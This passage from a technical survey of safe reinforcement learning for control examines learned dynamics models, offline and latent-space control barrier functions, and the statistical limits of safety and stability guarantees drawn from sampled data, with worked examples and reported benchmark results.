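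A learned model could greatly reduce the data needed for the point. Suppose the equation x' = x + bu is known except for b, and each observed x' has a random error of 0.01. If the stored actions have a root-mean-square size of 0.5, four transitions give b with a standard error of 0.01. The score-function method described earlier needed about 340 fresh samples to estimate the same derivative that accurately. A neural network is not given the equation, so it needs many more transitions, spread over the states and actions that the policy uses.

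A network that predicts only h(x') can make the same saving, because its targets also stay fixed when the policy changes. But the learner can reuse a full model for several barrier functions and the Lyapunov condition.

NLBAC uses its learned model only in the constraints. Its reward and Lyapunov critics still learn from real transitions, so the model does not directly reduce the data they need. Many other model-based methods also train on long trajectories simulated with the model. This can save more real environment steps, but any errors in the model then carry over to the critics.

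### How prediction errors reach the constraint

Let K be the Lipschitz constant of h, meaning that h changes by at most K per unit of distance between two states. If the predicted next state is wrong by at most e, the predicted h and the barrier residual are each wrong by at most Ke. This has the same effect on safety as an error of Ke in a network that predicts h(x') directly.

K = 1 for the point and the wall. At x = 0.9 with η = 0.2, if the model predicts a next state 0.01 too far from the wall, the constraint permits a push of 0.3 instead of 0.2. A safety margin of Ke would compensate for this error, but NLBAC's constraints don't include one.

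The same error affects the Lyapunov constraint most near the goal. With L proportional to |x|, the condition requires the distance to the goal to fall by β|x| in one step. Once |x| is below e/β, the prediction error can exceed the required decrease. With e = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the constraint cannot ensure progress once the state is within 0.1 of the goal.

NLBAC predicts only as far ahead as the barrier condition requires, which is one step for the unicycle, two for the cars and three for PVTOL, the simulated aircraft. With a learned certificate, one step is enough. Short predictions limit the build-up of errors. If each prediction adds an error of e and the dynamics multiply existing errors by up to 1.05 per step, the total error is at most 3.2e after three steps but 209e after 50.

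The condition itself also amplifies errors when an action takes several steps to affect h. NLBAC applies the barrier condition repeatedly. For two steps, with the same η each time, this gives

h(x₂) − 2(1 − η)h(x₁) + (1 − η)²h(x₀) ≥ 0.

The current value h(x₀) is exact, but the other two are predictions. With η = 0.2, an error of Ke in each can shift the residual by 2.6Ke. The three-step condition has larger coefficients, so the shift can reach 5.3Ke, even if the third prediction is as accurate as the first.

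A model can predict the next state accurately and still give the policy a poor gradient. If the model's learned coefficient on the action is 0.08 instead of 0.1, an action of 0.1 produces an error of only 0.002 in the predicted next state, but the gradient with respect to the action is 20 percent too small. Ju and colleagues warn that a wrong model can also make a safety filter correct actions in an inconsistent direction.

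### NLBAC against its baselines

Zhao and colleagues tested NLBAC on the unicycle, the five cars, PVTOL and a quadrotor in a physics simulator. They used ten random seeds for the first three tasks and five for the quadrotor. The baselines were LAC, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, MBPPO-Lagrangian and SAC-RCBF. MBPPO-Lagrangian trains largely on runs generated by a learned model. SAC-RCBF, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), combines SAC with a safety filter and uses its model to correct actions and speed up learning.

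The table gives average reward, then average safety cost, over the last 50 training episodes. NLBAC uses predefined barrier functions in the first three tasks and a learned certificate in the last.

| Task | NLBAC | SAC-RCBF | LAC | MBPPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 693; 0.00 | 490; 0.00 | −261; 54 | −198,574; 6.6 | 221; 5.0 |
| Five cars | 185; 0.00 | 155; 0.00 | 38; 138 | −0.2; 295 | 1.8; 63 |
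| PVTOL | 1,498; 0.66 | 82; 4.5 | −404; 259,311 | −27; 6,310 | −1,287; 921,073 |
| Quadrotor | 259; 0.09 | – | 109; 1,624 | 90; 1,835 | 239; 208 |

NLBAC earned the highest reward on every task, but it was not always the safest method. SAC-RCBF ended with no safety cost on the unicycle and car tasks, while NLBAC's learned certificate had a cost of 0.51 on the unicycle. On PVTOL, NLBAC had the lower final cost. SAC-RCBF has no quadrotor result because it needs a nominal model, which that task did not provide.

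Training on PVTOL also took less time with NLBAC (under three hours) than with SAC-RCBF (almost 27 hours), possibly because SAC-RCBF solves an optimisation problem for each action.

The very large costs on PVTOL call for some caution, because a few failed runs could dominate an average and the paper's table gives no measure of spread. Zhao and colleagues explain that they made the state spaces large, so a failing policy can drift far from the goal and collect severe penalties.

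NLBAC's higher reward on the first three tasks may partly reflect how fast it learns, rather than how well the other methods would eventually perform. Every method trained for 200 episodes on those tasks, which is little for algorithms that discard their data. On the quadrotor, with 1,100 episodes, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian came within 8 percent of NLBAC's reward, although their safety costs were still above 200. The paper plots learning curves but does not count the steps each method needs to reach a given level of performance.

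Zhao and colleagues then changed the dynamics without retraining the policies. On the unicycle, for example, they scaled the effect of forward speed by factors from 0.6 to 1.5. NLBAC's safety cost stayed at or near zero, as did SAC-RCBF's, but its reward fell noticeably in this test. These results measure the robustness of the trained policy, which no longer needs the model to choose actions.

The comparison with LAC does not isolate the benefit of a learned model. LAC has no barrier constraint, so its violations are unsurprising. It also minimises cost instead of maximising the reward used by NLBAC, averages its Lyapunov residuals without clipping, and has no backup policy. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. MBPPO-Lagrangian's poor results show that a learned model is not enough on its own, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that errors may have accumulated over its long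 model-generated rollouts.

NLBAC's ablation does not settle the question either, because both versions it compares use the learned model. With 15 seeds, it compares the augmented Lagrangian method with dual ascent, using five fixed learning rates on the unicycle and decaying rates on the cars and PVTOL. A direct test would compare NLBAC with an otherwise identical version that evaluates the constraints with critics that take the current action as an input. It would count the steps and violations before each version reaches the same performance.

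## Can the constraints be learned from a dataset that cannot be extended?

Most of the methods described so far keep adding new experience to the replay buffer. If a certificate wrongly rates an action as safe, the policy will eventually try that action, and the resulting transition corrects the certificate. Offline reinforcement learning lacks this correction because it trains on a fixed dataset, such as the logs of a machine too costly or dangerous to experiment with.

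Suppose a careful operator controlled the point and, near x = 0.9, never pushed toward the wall harder than 0.2. Many networks G(x, u) can predict the next distance to the wall perfectly on the stored data. One continues the straight line 1 − x − 0.1u, which is correct. Another levels off above u = 0.2 and predicts a distance of 0.08 for every harder push. With η = 0.2, the barrier condition requires a distance of at least 0.08, so every harder push satisfies it according to this network. If the reward favours speed and the largest possible push is 2, the policy chooses u = 2 and the point lands at x = 1.1, beyond the wall.

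In a growing buffer, that crash would add a transition with h(x') = −0.1, and the next fit would correct the network. With a fixed dataset, more training doesn't help, because the error on the stored data is already zero. As with any learned constraint, the policy also tends to find the actions that the network overrates.

### Learning only from stored actions

*V-OCBF* (December 2025) describes a way to learn a barrier function B(x) without evaluating untried actions. The designer supplies a function ℓ(x), such as the distance to the wall, that is negative at violations. Ideally, B satisfies

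B(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of B(x') }.

This is the state-only version of He and colleagues' equation, so B(x) is the smallest future ℓ under the safest actions. The paper derives this version from a continuous-time barrier condition by replacing the rate of change of B with the difference in B between consecutive states, so training needs no equations of motion.

To rule out the constant solutions that this equation also allows, V-OCBF uses a discounted target:

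(1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), B(x') }.

The target has no maximum over actions, because the data contain only the next states that stored actions produced. An ordinary least-squares fit would therefore average over those actions, so a state from which the operator usually crashed would look unsafe even if braking would have prevented the crash.

V-OCBF replaces the average with an expectile, which gives more weight to high values. The τ-expectile of a set of values y is the number m that minimises the average of

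w(y − m)², where w = τ if y is above m and 1 − τ if y is below it.

With τ = 0.5 this is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the largest value. For the car at x = 0.4 and speed 1, braking leads to a state with B = 0.05 and coasting to one with B = −0.05. Ignoring the discount, the expectile depends on how many of the stored actions brake:

| Stored actions that brake | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
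|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.049 |
| 10% | −0.04 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 1% | −0.049 | −0.042 | 0 |

The correct value is 0.05 in every row, so a rare good action has little effect on the estimate unless τ is very close to 1. If the data contain no braking, the estimate is −0.05 for any τ. The method then underestimates the state's value, which reduces performance but not safety.

A high τ is risky when outcomes depend partly on chance. In the earlier example with gusts, a push of 0.2 from x = 0.9 ends at a distance of 0.18 or −0.02 from the wall, with equal probability. The 0.9-expectile of these distances is 0.16, which is well within the safe range. The paper warns of this effect. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, raising τ from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the safety cost from 0 to 0.27 and cut the reward from 770 to 527.

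### The invariance claim and the filter's model

*V-OCBF* claims one-step forward invariance for control-affine systems if B and its derivatives along the dynamics are exact. The reasoning is that if B(x) ≥ 0 and the undiscounted equation holds, some action leads to a next state where B is at least as high as at x. The paper's formal proof covers only the finite-difference approximation.

This argument fails with the discounted target, even when the fit is perfect. At x = 0.47 and speed 1, the car goes 0.02 past the wall even under full braking. But with γ = 0.99, the value used in the paper, the exact discounted B at that state is about +0.0015, so the state counts as safe. B is positive because the term (1 − γ)ℓ(x) adds a small positive amount for the car's remaining distance at each step before the crash.

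V-OCBF's learned model enters only when B, which takes only the state as input, serves as a safety filter. The filter requires

∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −B(x).

Here f(x) + g(x)u is the state's rate of change, which the model estimates. As in BLAC's backup controller, a slack variable keeps the problem solvable when no action meets the condition.

Untried actions become a problem again at this stage because the filter can choose any action within the system's limits. The control-affine form solves this problem for the point. If the stored pushes range from −1 to 0.2, a model that is linear in u learns the coefficient 0.1 and correctly predicts the effect of a push of 0.8. This approach would fail if the operator had always pushed equally hard, or if the real motor behaved differently at high power.

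### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Other methods assign low barrier values to the states that untried actions would reach. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) presents one that needs only safe demonstrations. It fits a behavioural cloning model, which estimates how likely the demonstrator was to take each action in each state. It then samples random actions at the stored states and keeps those whose probability density under this model is below a threshold. A learned dynamics model predicts where these actions lead, and the barrier function is trained to be negative there and positive at the stored states.

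At x = 0.9, a push of 0.8 is unlikely under the operator's behaviour. The model predicts x' = 0.98, which becomes an unsafe example without requiring a crash. But an unlikely action can also be harmless. If the operator rarely pushed hard to the left at x = 0.9, a push of −2, which moves the system to x = 0.7, also produces an "unsafe" example, even though the operator often visited 0.7 safely. The barrier function then receives contradictory labels for x = 0.7.

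The method also assumes that the demonstrations contain no irrecoverable states, because it would label them safe.

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, avoid a fixed threshold between familiar and unfamiliar actions. Their conservative control barrier function trains on states labelled safe or unsafe, with an extra penalty adapted from conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that lowers the predicted return of actions absent from the data. At each safe stored state, they sample actions uniformly, predict the next states with a learned model and penalise

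T ln Σ exp(B(x'_v)/T),

where x'_v is the predicted next state for sampled action v and T is a temperature. This is a smooth version of the maximum. If T = 0.5 and two next states have ratings of 1 and 0, 88 percent of the downward pressure falls on the state rated 1. Other terms in the loss keep B positive at states labelled safe. In the example, many stored visits hold up the rating of x = 0.7, but nothing holds up the rating of x = 0.98.

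Both methods rely on the model during training. If the model wrongly predicted that a push of 0.8 would end at 0.92, neither method would learn that 0.98 is unfamiliar.

| Requirement | V-OCBF | Conservative barrier | In-distribution barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety information | ℓ(x) at every stored state | Labels for safe and unsafe states | Demonstrations known to be safe |
| Unsafe examples | Needed to identify irrecoverable states | Yes | No |
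| Control-affine model in training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Control-affine model in the filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treatment of untried actions | Leaves them out of training | Lowers B where they lead | Labels the resulting states unsafe |

V-OCBF's recursion can run on data without violations, but B would then be positive at every stored state. It would be positive even at a state from which the car is bound to crash, if no stored run continued to the crash.

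Labelling can be a large part of the work for the other methods. To reduce it, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, label only a small part of the dataset themselves and use an analysis of unfamiliar states to label the rest. Their data can come from several imperfect policies or from manual control. In tests on real robots, they report that their method avoided moving obstacles more safely and less conservatively than existing methods.

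### How much caution do the barriers add?

*V-OCBF* compares these methods on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle. The barrier methods all filter the same cloned controller. The plain neural barrier does not treat unfamiliar states differently. FISOR, an offline reinforcement learning method, uses no filter and learns a policy within the states it classifies as recoverable. The last column shows the estimated share of starting states from which each method stays safe.

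| Method | Safe episodes | Safe starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned controller, no filter | 48.9% | 42.5% |
| Plain neural barrier | 92.5% | 81.9% |
| In-distribution barrier | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Conservative barrier | 93.6% | 90.9% |
| FISOR | 95.8% | 90.1% |
| V-OCBF | 98.3% | 92.6% |

The paper criticises conservative barriers for substantially underestimating the safe region, but here the difference from V-OCBF is under two percentage points.

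Much of V-OCBF's advantage seems to come from the recursion, which passes information about later violations back to earlier states. With τ = 0.5, which removes the expectile's preference for good actions, 96.5 percent of episodes were still safe. The main experiments reportedly used τ = 0.9, but the 98.3 percent in the table matches the separate result for τ = 0.99, while the result for τ = 0.9 was 97.7 percent.

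The learned model had a modest effect on safety when only the filter used it. Replacing the model with the true equations raised the share of safe episodes to 99.5 percent, and stopping its training after a quarter of the usual steps lowered that share to 96.3 percent. Training the barrier itself through the learned model lowered the share to 94.6 percent, which supports keeping the model out of barrier training.

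This vehicle is only a mild test of untried actions, however, because the dataset comes from 1,500 runs with random steering across the whole permitted range. It doesn't have the kind of gap left by the operator who never pushed hard near the wall. The paper also reports that V-OCBF had fewer violations than the other methods on standard offline datasets for five simulated robots.

Tabbara and Sibai found larger differences between the barriers. The table shows their results with a cloned controller. For navigation, it gives the percentage of runs with a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal. For the two simulated robots, it gives normalised safety cost, then normalised reward. A cost below 1 counts as safe.

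| Task | No filter | Plain neural barrier | Conservative barrier | In-distribution barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation from position | 21.8; 96.2 | 0; 95.2 | 0; 95.4 | 3.4; 9.6 |
| Navigation from images | 36; 98 | 6; 68 | 0; 86 | 14; 96 |
| Swimmer | 2.26; 0.44 | 5.05; 0.40 | 0.94; 0.39 | 3.80; 0.36 |
| Hopper | 0.19; 0.04 | 0.23; 0.04 | 0.09; 0.04 | 4.71; 0.33 |

The plain barrier more than doubled the swimmer's safety cost. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the filtered swimmer moved further from the training data, where the barrier was unreliable. The conservative penalty prevented this, but it made no difference to collisions in navigation from position. In navigation from images, fewer runs reached the goal with the penalty than with no filter. Even with the penalty, the cost stayed above the limit of 1 on both robots with one of the five controllers they tested.

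The in-distribution barrier did better in Castañeda and colleagues' own image-based simulations. It cut the time a robot spent in collision or outside the room from 46.7 to 0.3 percent, and the time a car spent in collision from 81 to 1.6 percent. A simpler filter that refused unlikely actions, at its strictest setting, cut these figures to 2.5 and 8.8 percent and changed the controller's actions much more. Contradictory labels may explain part of the difference from Tabbara and Sibai's results, since their navigation data contain closely spaced runs. Tabbara and Sibai also found the method sensitive to its density threshold, and some thresholds made the barrier return the same value everywhere.

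### Barriers in learned latent spaces

A robot that uses a camera usually compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector. A filter that works on this vector can avoid only the obstacles that the vector represents.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how much caution this causes. It groups stored transitions with similar latent vectors and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe transitions and one unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to refuse the unsafe one. The "overlap" is the share of all safe transitions that lie in cells with at least one unsafe transition.

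In the simulated task, a ball rolls through a maze with a randomly placed block. The experiment compared three encoders, the networks that produce the latent vector, using 3,000 episodes of random actions. The trained filters can distinguish transitions within a cell, and each accepts about 2 percent of unsafe actions.

| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
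| Trained to predict the next latent vector | 96–97% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Same, with safety labels added to training | 94–96% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 72% |

The prediction-trained encoder discarded information about the block. In some pairs of scenes, only the block's position differed, making the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter never distinguished between these scenes when it used the prediction-trained encoder, but it did in 86 percent of pairs when it used the separate encoder. More transitions would not remove the excess caution unless the encoder also learned to represent the block.

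About 7 percent of episodes with the less cautious filter ended in contact with a wall or the block, compared with 4 and 1 percent for the other two filters and 48 percent without a filter. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions, not on actions chosen by a planner, and they leave a bound for planned actions to future work.

In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) address a different problem, the shape of the learned function. They prove that the steepness of a latent safety value grows in proportion to the steepness of the signal that marks failures. If that signal jumps at the boundary, the barrier can be too steep for smooth corrections. Their method, LatentCBF, trains with a smoother signal. In simulation and on a real robot arm, its task-completion rate was double that of earlier filters that switch to a backup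 controller.

Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, give an example of a filter taking the system away from its training data. They trained a latent barrier for a simulated seven-joint robot arm on transitions from a planner that ignored obstacles, then used the barrier to correct that planner's steps. The planner moves directly in the latent space, so the filter needs no dynamics model to compute the next latent vector, but decoding that vector into joint angles can still introduce errors.

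With one fixed obstacle, the arm reached its target without a collision in 75.6 percent of trials, compared with 63.6 percent for the best version of a collision classifier. With four possible obstacle positions, the barrier's success rate was 83.8 percent. With random obstacles, it fell to 33 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for Ravula and Ramesh's reproduction of the original classifier-based planner.

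Ravula and Ramesh attribute the drop partly to the complexity of random obstacles and partly to a mismatch between the training transitions and the states that the corrected planner visits. Before correction, the barrier's average value was −0.28. At that value and the best setting, η = 0.05, the barrier condition requires only that the next value be at least −0.265, so it hardly moves the arm away from danger. They propose collecting new transitions with the corrected planner and retraining on them, which is impossible when the dataset is fixed.

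## What does satisfying the constraints on sampled data guarantee?

A barrier function proves safety only if its inequality holds at every state the system can reach. Training shows only that the average residual is small over states in the replay buffer. Some of those states may still violate the inequality, and the buffer may lack states that the finished policy will visit. Critic errors and incomplete optimisation weaken the evidence further.

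### One violation among a hundred states

Suppose a minibatch contains 100 states, with a residual of −0.01 at 99 of them and +0.5 at the last. The mean residual is −0.0049, so a constraint on the mean holds. But for the point at x = 0.5 with η = 0.2, a residual of 0.5 means the next state is 1.1, beyond the wall.

Clipping each residual at zero before averaging gives 0.005, which reveals the violation. Unlike the unclipped mean, the clipped average also limits how common large violations can be. By Markov's inequality, the share of states with a residual of at least δ is at most the clipped average divided by δ. Here, at most 5 percent of the states can have a residual of 0.1 or more.

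A clipped average of exactly zero would be strong evidence that the condition holds throughout the safe set if the average were taken over a distribution with positive density everywhere in that set. If h, the policy and the dynamics are continuous, a violation at one state extends to a small region around it, which has positive probability and would make the average positive. But a minibatch contains only finitely many states, and a neural network can satisfy the condition at all of them and violate it in between.

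### What the three theorems average over

The theorems behind LAC, BLAC and LBAC concern states that the current policy visits, but all three algorithms train on buffer states.

| Method | Distribution in the theorem | Residuals in training | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | Long-run distribution under the current policy | Unclipped | Expected cost tends to zero |
| BLAC | The same | Clipped, with predicted next states | Expected cost tends to zero |
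| LBAC | Average over the first N steps under the current policy | Unclipped | Runs from safe states reach the goal safely |

LAC's theorem assumes ergodicity, here meaning that the states settle into the same long-run distribution wherever the run starts. This lets one average represent every starting state, but it excludes some of the failures that a stability proof should detect. For example, the theorem does not apply to a policy that reaches the goal when it starts on the right but stands still when it starts on the left, because its long-run behavior depends on where it starts.

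*Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee* states that ergodicity is hard to verify in practice and suggests using long simulations and the Gelman-Rubin diagnostic, which compares the variation between runs with the variation within them. If all the test runs started on the right, they would give similar results and not reveal the trap on the left.

The same paper describes an ergodic system as one that can reach every state from every other state. Taken literally, this conflicts with stability in mean cost, because the system would keep leaving the goal and its average cost would stay positive. Assuming only that the system has a single long-run distribution avoids the conflict, because all the probability can end up at the goal.

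Even when LAC's conclusion holds and the expected cost tends to zero, the cost along a single trajectory may not. The probability that the cost exceeds any fixed positive level at step t does tend to zero. Suppose, however, that a fault knocks the point away from the goal for one step, with probability 1/t at step t. The expected cost still tends to zero, but if the faults are independent, almost every run has infinitely many of them, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

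Han and colleagues' extension of the result to every starting state also has a small gap. They argue that one bad starting state would raise the average cost because the starting density is positive there. But a single state has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so the argument holds only for almost all starting states.

BLAC's lemma replaces LAC's cost term with βL. As with LAC, the inequality can hold over the long-run distribution only if the average of L is zero, so β does not set a convergence rate in the lemma. Zhao and colleagues remark that their Lyapunov condition gives exponential stability, which would also imply Lyapunov stability. That conclusion requires the inequality to hold at every state, but the lemma uses only an average. They define safety by a barrier condition that must hold at every safe state, and they give no theorem that derives this condition from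 the minibatch average.

LBAC's theorem uses N in two ways. In the statement, N is the maximum episode length, which is 200 in the experiment. In the proof, N is the last step at which any run could still be between the goal and the unsafe region. The difference matters if some runs get stuck there.

Suppose nine runs in ten cost 2 per step and reach the goal after 200 steps, while the tenth stands still forever at a cost of 1 per step. With γ = 0.999, V starts at about 363 for the first nine and stays at 1,000 for the tenth. The average of V over all runs, counting finished runs as zero, falls from 426 to 100 over the 200 steps, or by 1.63 per step. The average cost is 1.9 per step, so LBAC's inequality holds for any α₄ below 0.86, although a tenth of the runs never reach the goal. With the proof's definition, N would be infinite for this policy and the inequality would fail, but episodes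 of 200 steps are too short to reveal this.

Averaging over random outcomes is less of a problem than averaging over states. Suppose that at every state, the expected next value of a non-negative function L is no higher than its current value. By a standard result for such processes, the probability that L ever reaches a level a is then at most L(x₀)/a, where x₀ is the initial state. For example, if L starts at 1 and is at least 20 everywhere near a wall, the probability that a run comes near the wall is at most 5 percent. This bound covers whole trajectories, but it requires the inequality to hold at every state.

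### Buffer states and future states

In the example with 100 states, the violating state makes up 1 percent of the sample. If the new policy visits it 2 percent of the time, the average residual rises from −0.0049 to +0.0002. The constraint then fails on average, even though the policy's action has not changed at any state.

If the policy visits every region at most k times as often as that region appears in the buffer, the share of its samples that violate the constraints is at most k times the share in the buffer. With k = 50, a share of 0.1 percent in the buffer could become 5 percent under the policy. There is no such limit if the policy reaches a region that is missing from the buffer.

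One violation can also lead to more. If the policy moves the state away from the sampled data, its next action depends on how the network extrapolates, and that action may move the state even further away.

### Critic errors and unfinished training

A network can serve as a Lyapunov function in a proof even if its cost estimates are wrong, provided its output is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and decreases as required at every state. BLAC applies its network to both the present and the predicted next state, so the shape of the learned function matters more than the accuracy of its cost estimates.

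LAC depends more on the critic's accuracy because it compares the critic's value for the current policy's action at the next state with its value for a stored action at the present state. In the earlier example of a policy that stands still at x' = 0.9, both values were 90 and the residual was 0.45. If the critic overestimates the cost of the stored action by 1, or about 1 percent, the residual becomes −0.55 and the policy satisfies the constraint without moving.

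Adding a correction to the policy does not necessarily solve the problem. In *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning*, Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin (2021) examine a continuous-time actor-critic method whose policy includes a term meant to compensate for network errors. They identify a problem in the method's stability analysis, which uses the value function itself, and give a counterexample to the control scheme. They also prove a convergence result for the critic's weights, but it holds only if the environment has already been stabilised. The counterexample does not apply directly to LAC or BLAC, which use different updates and work in discrete time.

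Training also tends to stop with some violations left. In BLAC, an average clipped barrier residual of 0.001 over 256 states could come from a single residual of 0.256, which is enough to move the point from 0.1 inside the wall to 0.176 beyond it in one step. The algorithm then updates the policy again, so even a minibatch with no violations applies only to the policy before that update.

LAC's pseudocode repeats training until the sampled constraint holds, which adds a selection effect. Suppose the true average residual is +0.01, which violates the constraint, and each check has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single check passes 31 percent of the time. If the algorithm makes up to ten independent checks and stops at the first pass, it accepts the violating policy 98 percent of the time.

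### Testing the finished policy

For a valid test, the researcher fixes the policy after training, collects new data with it and counts the violations. If the true violating share is p, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10,000, this probability is 1 percent when p is about 0.00046. Finding no violations in 10,000 samples therefore gives 99 percent confidence that the violating share is at most about 0.046 percent. With one violation, the limit rises to about 0.066 percent.

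This guarantee weakens over a long run. For 1,000 steps from the same distribution, adding the risks of the individual steps (the union bound) gives a probability of at least one violation that could be as high as 46 percent. If the steps were independent, it could still be as high as 37 percent. Lowering the union bound to 1 percent would take about 460,000 independent samples without a violation.

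Steps from one run are not independent, because each state depends on the one before. Ten runs of 1,000 steps may contain little more information than ten samples. It is safer to count whole runs. If 459 independent runs contain no violations, then with 99 percent confidence at most 1 percent of all runs would contain one. With runs of 1,000 steps, this takes about as much data as the previous calculation, but it does not assume that steps within a run are independent.

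Counting the runs that stay safe throughout tests a chance constraint, which Kushwaha and Biron define as a minimum probability that the system stays safe at every step. The result applies only to the starting states, disturbances and run length that the researcher sampled.

Buffer transitions used in training are unsuitable for such a test. The algorithm adjusted the policy to reduce residuals at those states, so residuals may be higher at new states. The transitions also come from older policies, and neighbouring transitions are correlated. Drawing a random minibatch does not remove these problems, because it comes from the same buffer. Setting aside part of the buffer before training avoids testing on states used to adjust the policy, but the held-out states still come from older policies.

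One could try to correct for the training by requiring the bound to hold for every policy the network could represent. For K possible policies and n independent samples, a simple version limits the violating share to

(ln K + ln 100)/n

with 99 percent confidence. The policy network in LBAC's experiment has about 68,000 parameters. If each takes 32 bits, ln K is about 1.5 million. Even a million independent transitions would give a limit above 100 percent, which says nothing. Sharper bounds exist, but a fresh test is much simpler.

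The fresh data also has to stay separate from training. If a policy fails and the researcher retrains it until it passes on the same test set, that set becomes training data. Collecting a new set for each attempt avoids this, but each test then needs a higher confidence level. For 99 percent confidence over five attempts, each test can use 99.8 percent, which raises the limit for 10,000 clean samples from 0.046 to 0.062 percent.

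### A stability theorem for finite data

These tests cover a finite period, but stability concerns what happens as time goes to infinity. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* tries to connect the two with a theorem that uses M independent runs of T steps each. The current policy must generate all of these runs, so a replay buffer filled by older policies does not meet the theorem's conditions.

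The cost c is the squared distance from the goal, capped at c̄, and L must lie between α₁c and α₂c. The average of

L(x') − L(x) + α₃c

over all the sampled steps must be at most −ε, where ε is a positive safety margin. This margin has to cover two errors. Runs of finite length give too much weight to early states, and a finite number of runs adds sampling noise.

To limit the first error, the theorem assumes a known exponent q below 1. If Dₜ is the distance between the state distribution at step t and the long-run distribution, measured on a scale from 0 to 2, then D₁ + … + D_T must be at most 2T^q. The required length is

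T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−q)), with b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄.

The confidence that the system is stable is then at least

1 − exp(−2M[(ε − 2b₁T^(q−1))/b₂]²), with b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄.

For a fixed margin and run length, raising the confidence from 99 to 99.9 percent takes 1.5 times as many runs. A higher cap c̄ gives the policy better information when it is far from the goal but loosens the bound.

The theorem requires far more data than was used in the experiment, in which a controller balances a pole on a cart. The settings are ε = 0.0001, c̄ = 1,000 and α₃ = 0.005. L includes a term of 0.01c, so α₂ is at least 0.01 and b₁ is at least 15. With these values, the theorem requires at least 150,000 steps per run, even with q close to zero. Each training iteration used 20 runs of 250 steps. Even if the error from the runs' finite length vanished, 99 percent confidence would require about 144 billion runs.

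More data would not solve the problem, because the theorem's two conditions contradict each other as printed. As in LAC's proof, the changes in L along a run add up to its last value minus its first. Since L and c are never negative and L is at most α₂c̄, the average can be at most −ε only if

ε ≤ α₂c̄/T.

The minimum length, however, requires

ε ≥ (α₂ + α₃)c̄/T^(1−q).

Combining the two gives T^q ≤ α₂/(α₂ + α₃). The right side is less than 1, so no run of one or more steps can satisfy this. The safety margin must shrink in proportion to 1/T, but the theorem's allowance for finite-length error shrinks more slowly.

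The assumption about convergence also excludes many stable systems. Under the policy u = −x, the point moves a tenth of the way to the goal at each step but never lands exactly on it. The long-run distribution puts all its probability at zero, while the distribution at every finite step puts none there. The distance Dₜ between them stays at its maximum of 2, so the sum is 2T, which exceeds 2T^q for every T above 1. A measure that accounted for how close the point is to the goal would avoid this problem. Both objections follow from the printed definitions, and the paper does not discuss them.

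The learning algorithm, L-REINFORCE, also stops when some α₃ makes the sampled condition hold. The confidence formula requires L, α₃ and the policy to be fixed before the test, so a valid test would need new runs.

The simulation is still evidence about the algorithm. L-REINFORCE stabilised the cart and pole from several starting positions. With REINFORCE, a standard method that learns from complete runs, the cart did not settle at its target and the pole's angle oscillated. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* appeared in the journal *Automatica* in 2026.

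### From sampled points to whole regions

If the residual C changes by at most K per unit of distance, a check at one state can be extended to the states around it. When C(x) = −m at a checked state x, the condition also holds at every state within m/K of x. If these neighbourhoods cover the whole safe set, the condition holds everywhere in it.

For the point under the policy u = −x, with η = 0.2, the residual is

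C(x) = 0.8(1 − x) − (1 − 0.9x) = −0.2 + 0.1x.

The residual is at most −0.1 between 0 and 1, and its true rate of change is 0.1. A single check at x = 0.5 gives a residual of −0.15, so the residual cannot be positive at any state within 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 of that point, which includes the whole interval. A researcher who bounds the parts of the formula separately gets a rate-of-change bound of K = 0.8 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.9 and needs ten evenly spaced checks.

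Each additional state variable multiplies the number of checks. The quadrotor in Du and colleagues' experiment has two position variables, with ranges of 3 and 1.8, and two velocity variables, each with a range of 0.5. Dividing this space into cells with sides of 0.02 gives 8.4 million cells. Halving the sides multiplies the number by 16, to 135 million.

A quadrotor that moves in three dimensions usually has 12 state variables. Ten values for each give 10¹² combinations, and checking them all at a million per second would take almost 12 days. Halving the spacing between values would increase that to about 130 years. Refining the grid only where the margin is small can reduce the work considerably, but the number of cells can still grow exponentially with dimension.

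Kushwaha and Biron describe a method by Berkenkamp and colleagues that checks a Lyapunov function on such a grid. A Gaussian process predicts the next state and supplies an upper bound on the next value of V. The decrease in V must exceed Kτ, where τ measures the grid spacing and

K = K_V K_f (K_π + 1) + K_V.

K_V, K_f and K_π limit how quickly V, the dynamics and the policy can change. For the point with V(x) = |x| and u = −x, all three can be 1, so K = 3. The actual decrease is 0.1|x|. With τ = 0.001, the check succeeds only where |x| > 0.03. Closer to the goal, the decrease is too small to verify on this grid, so that region needs a separate argument. The method also assumes a safe initial policy.

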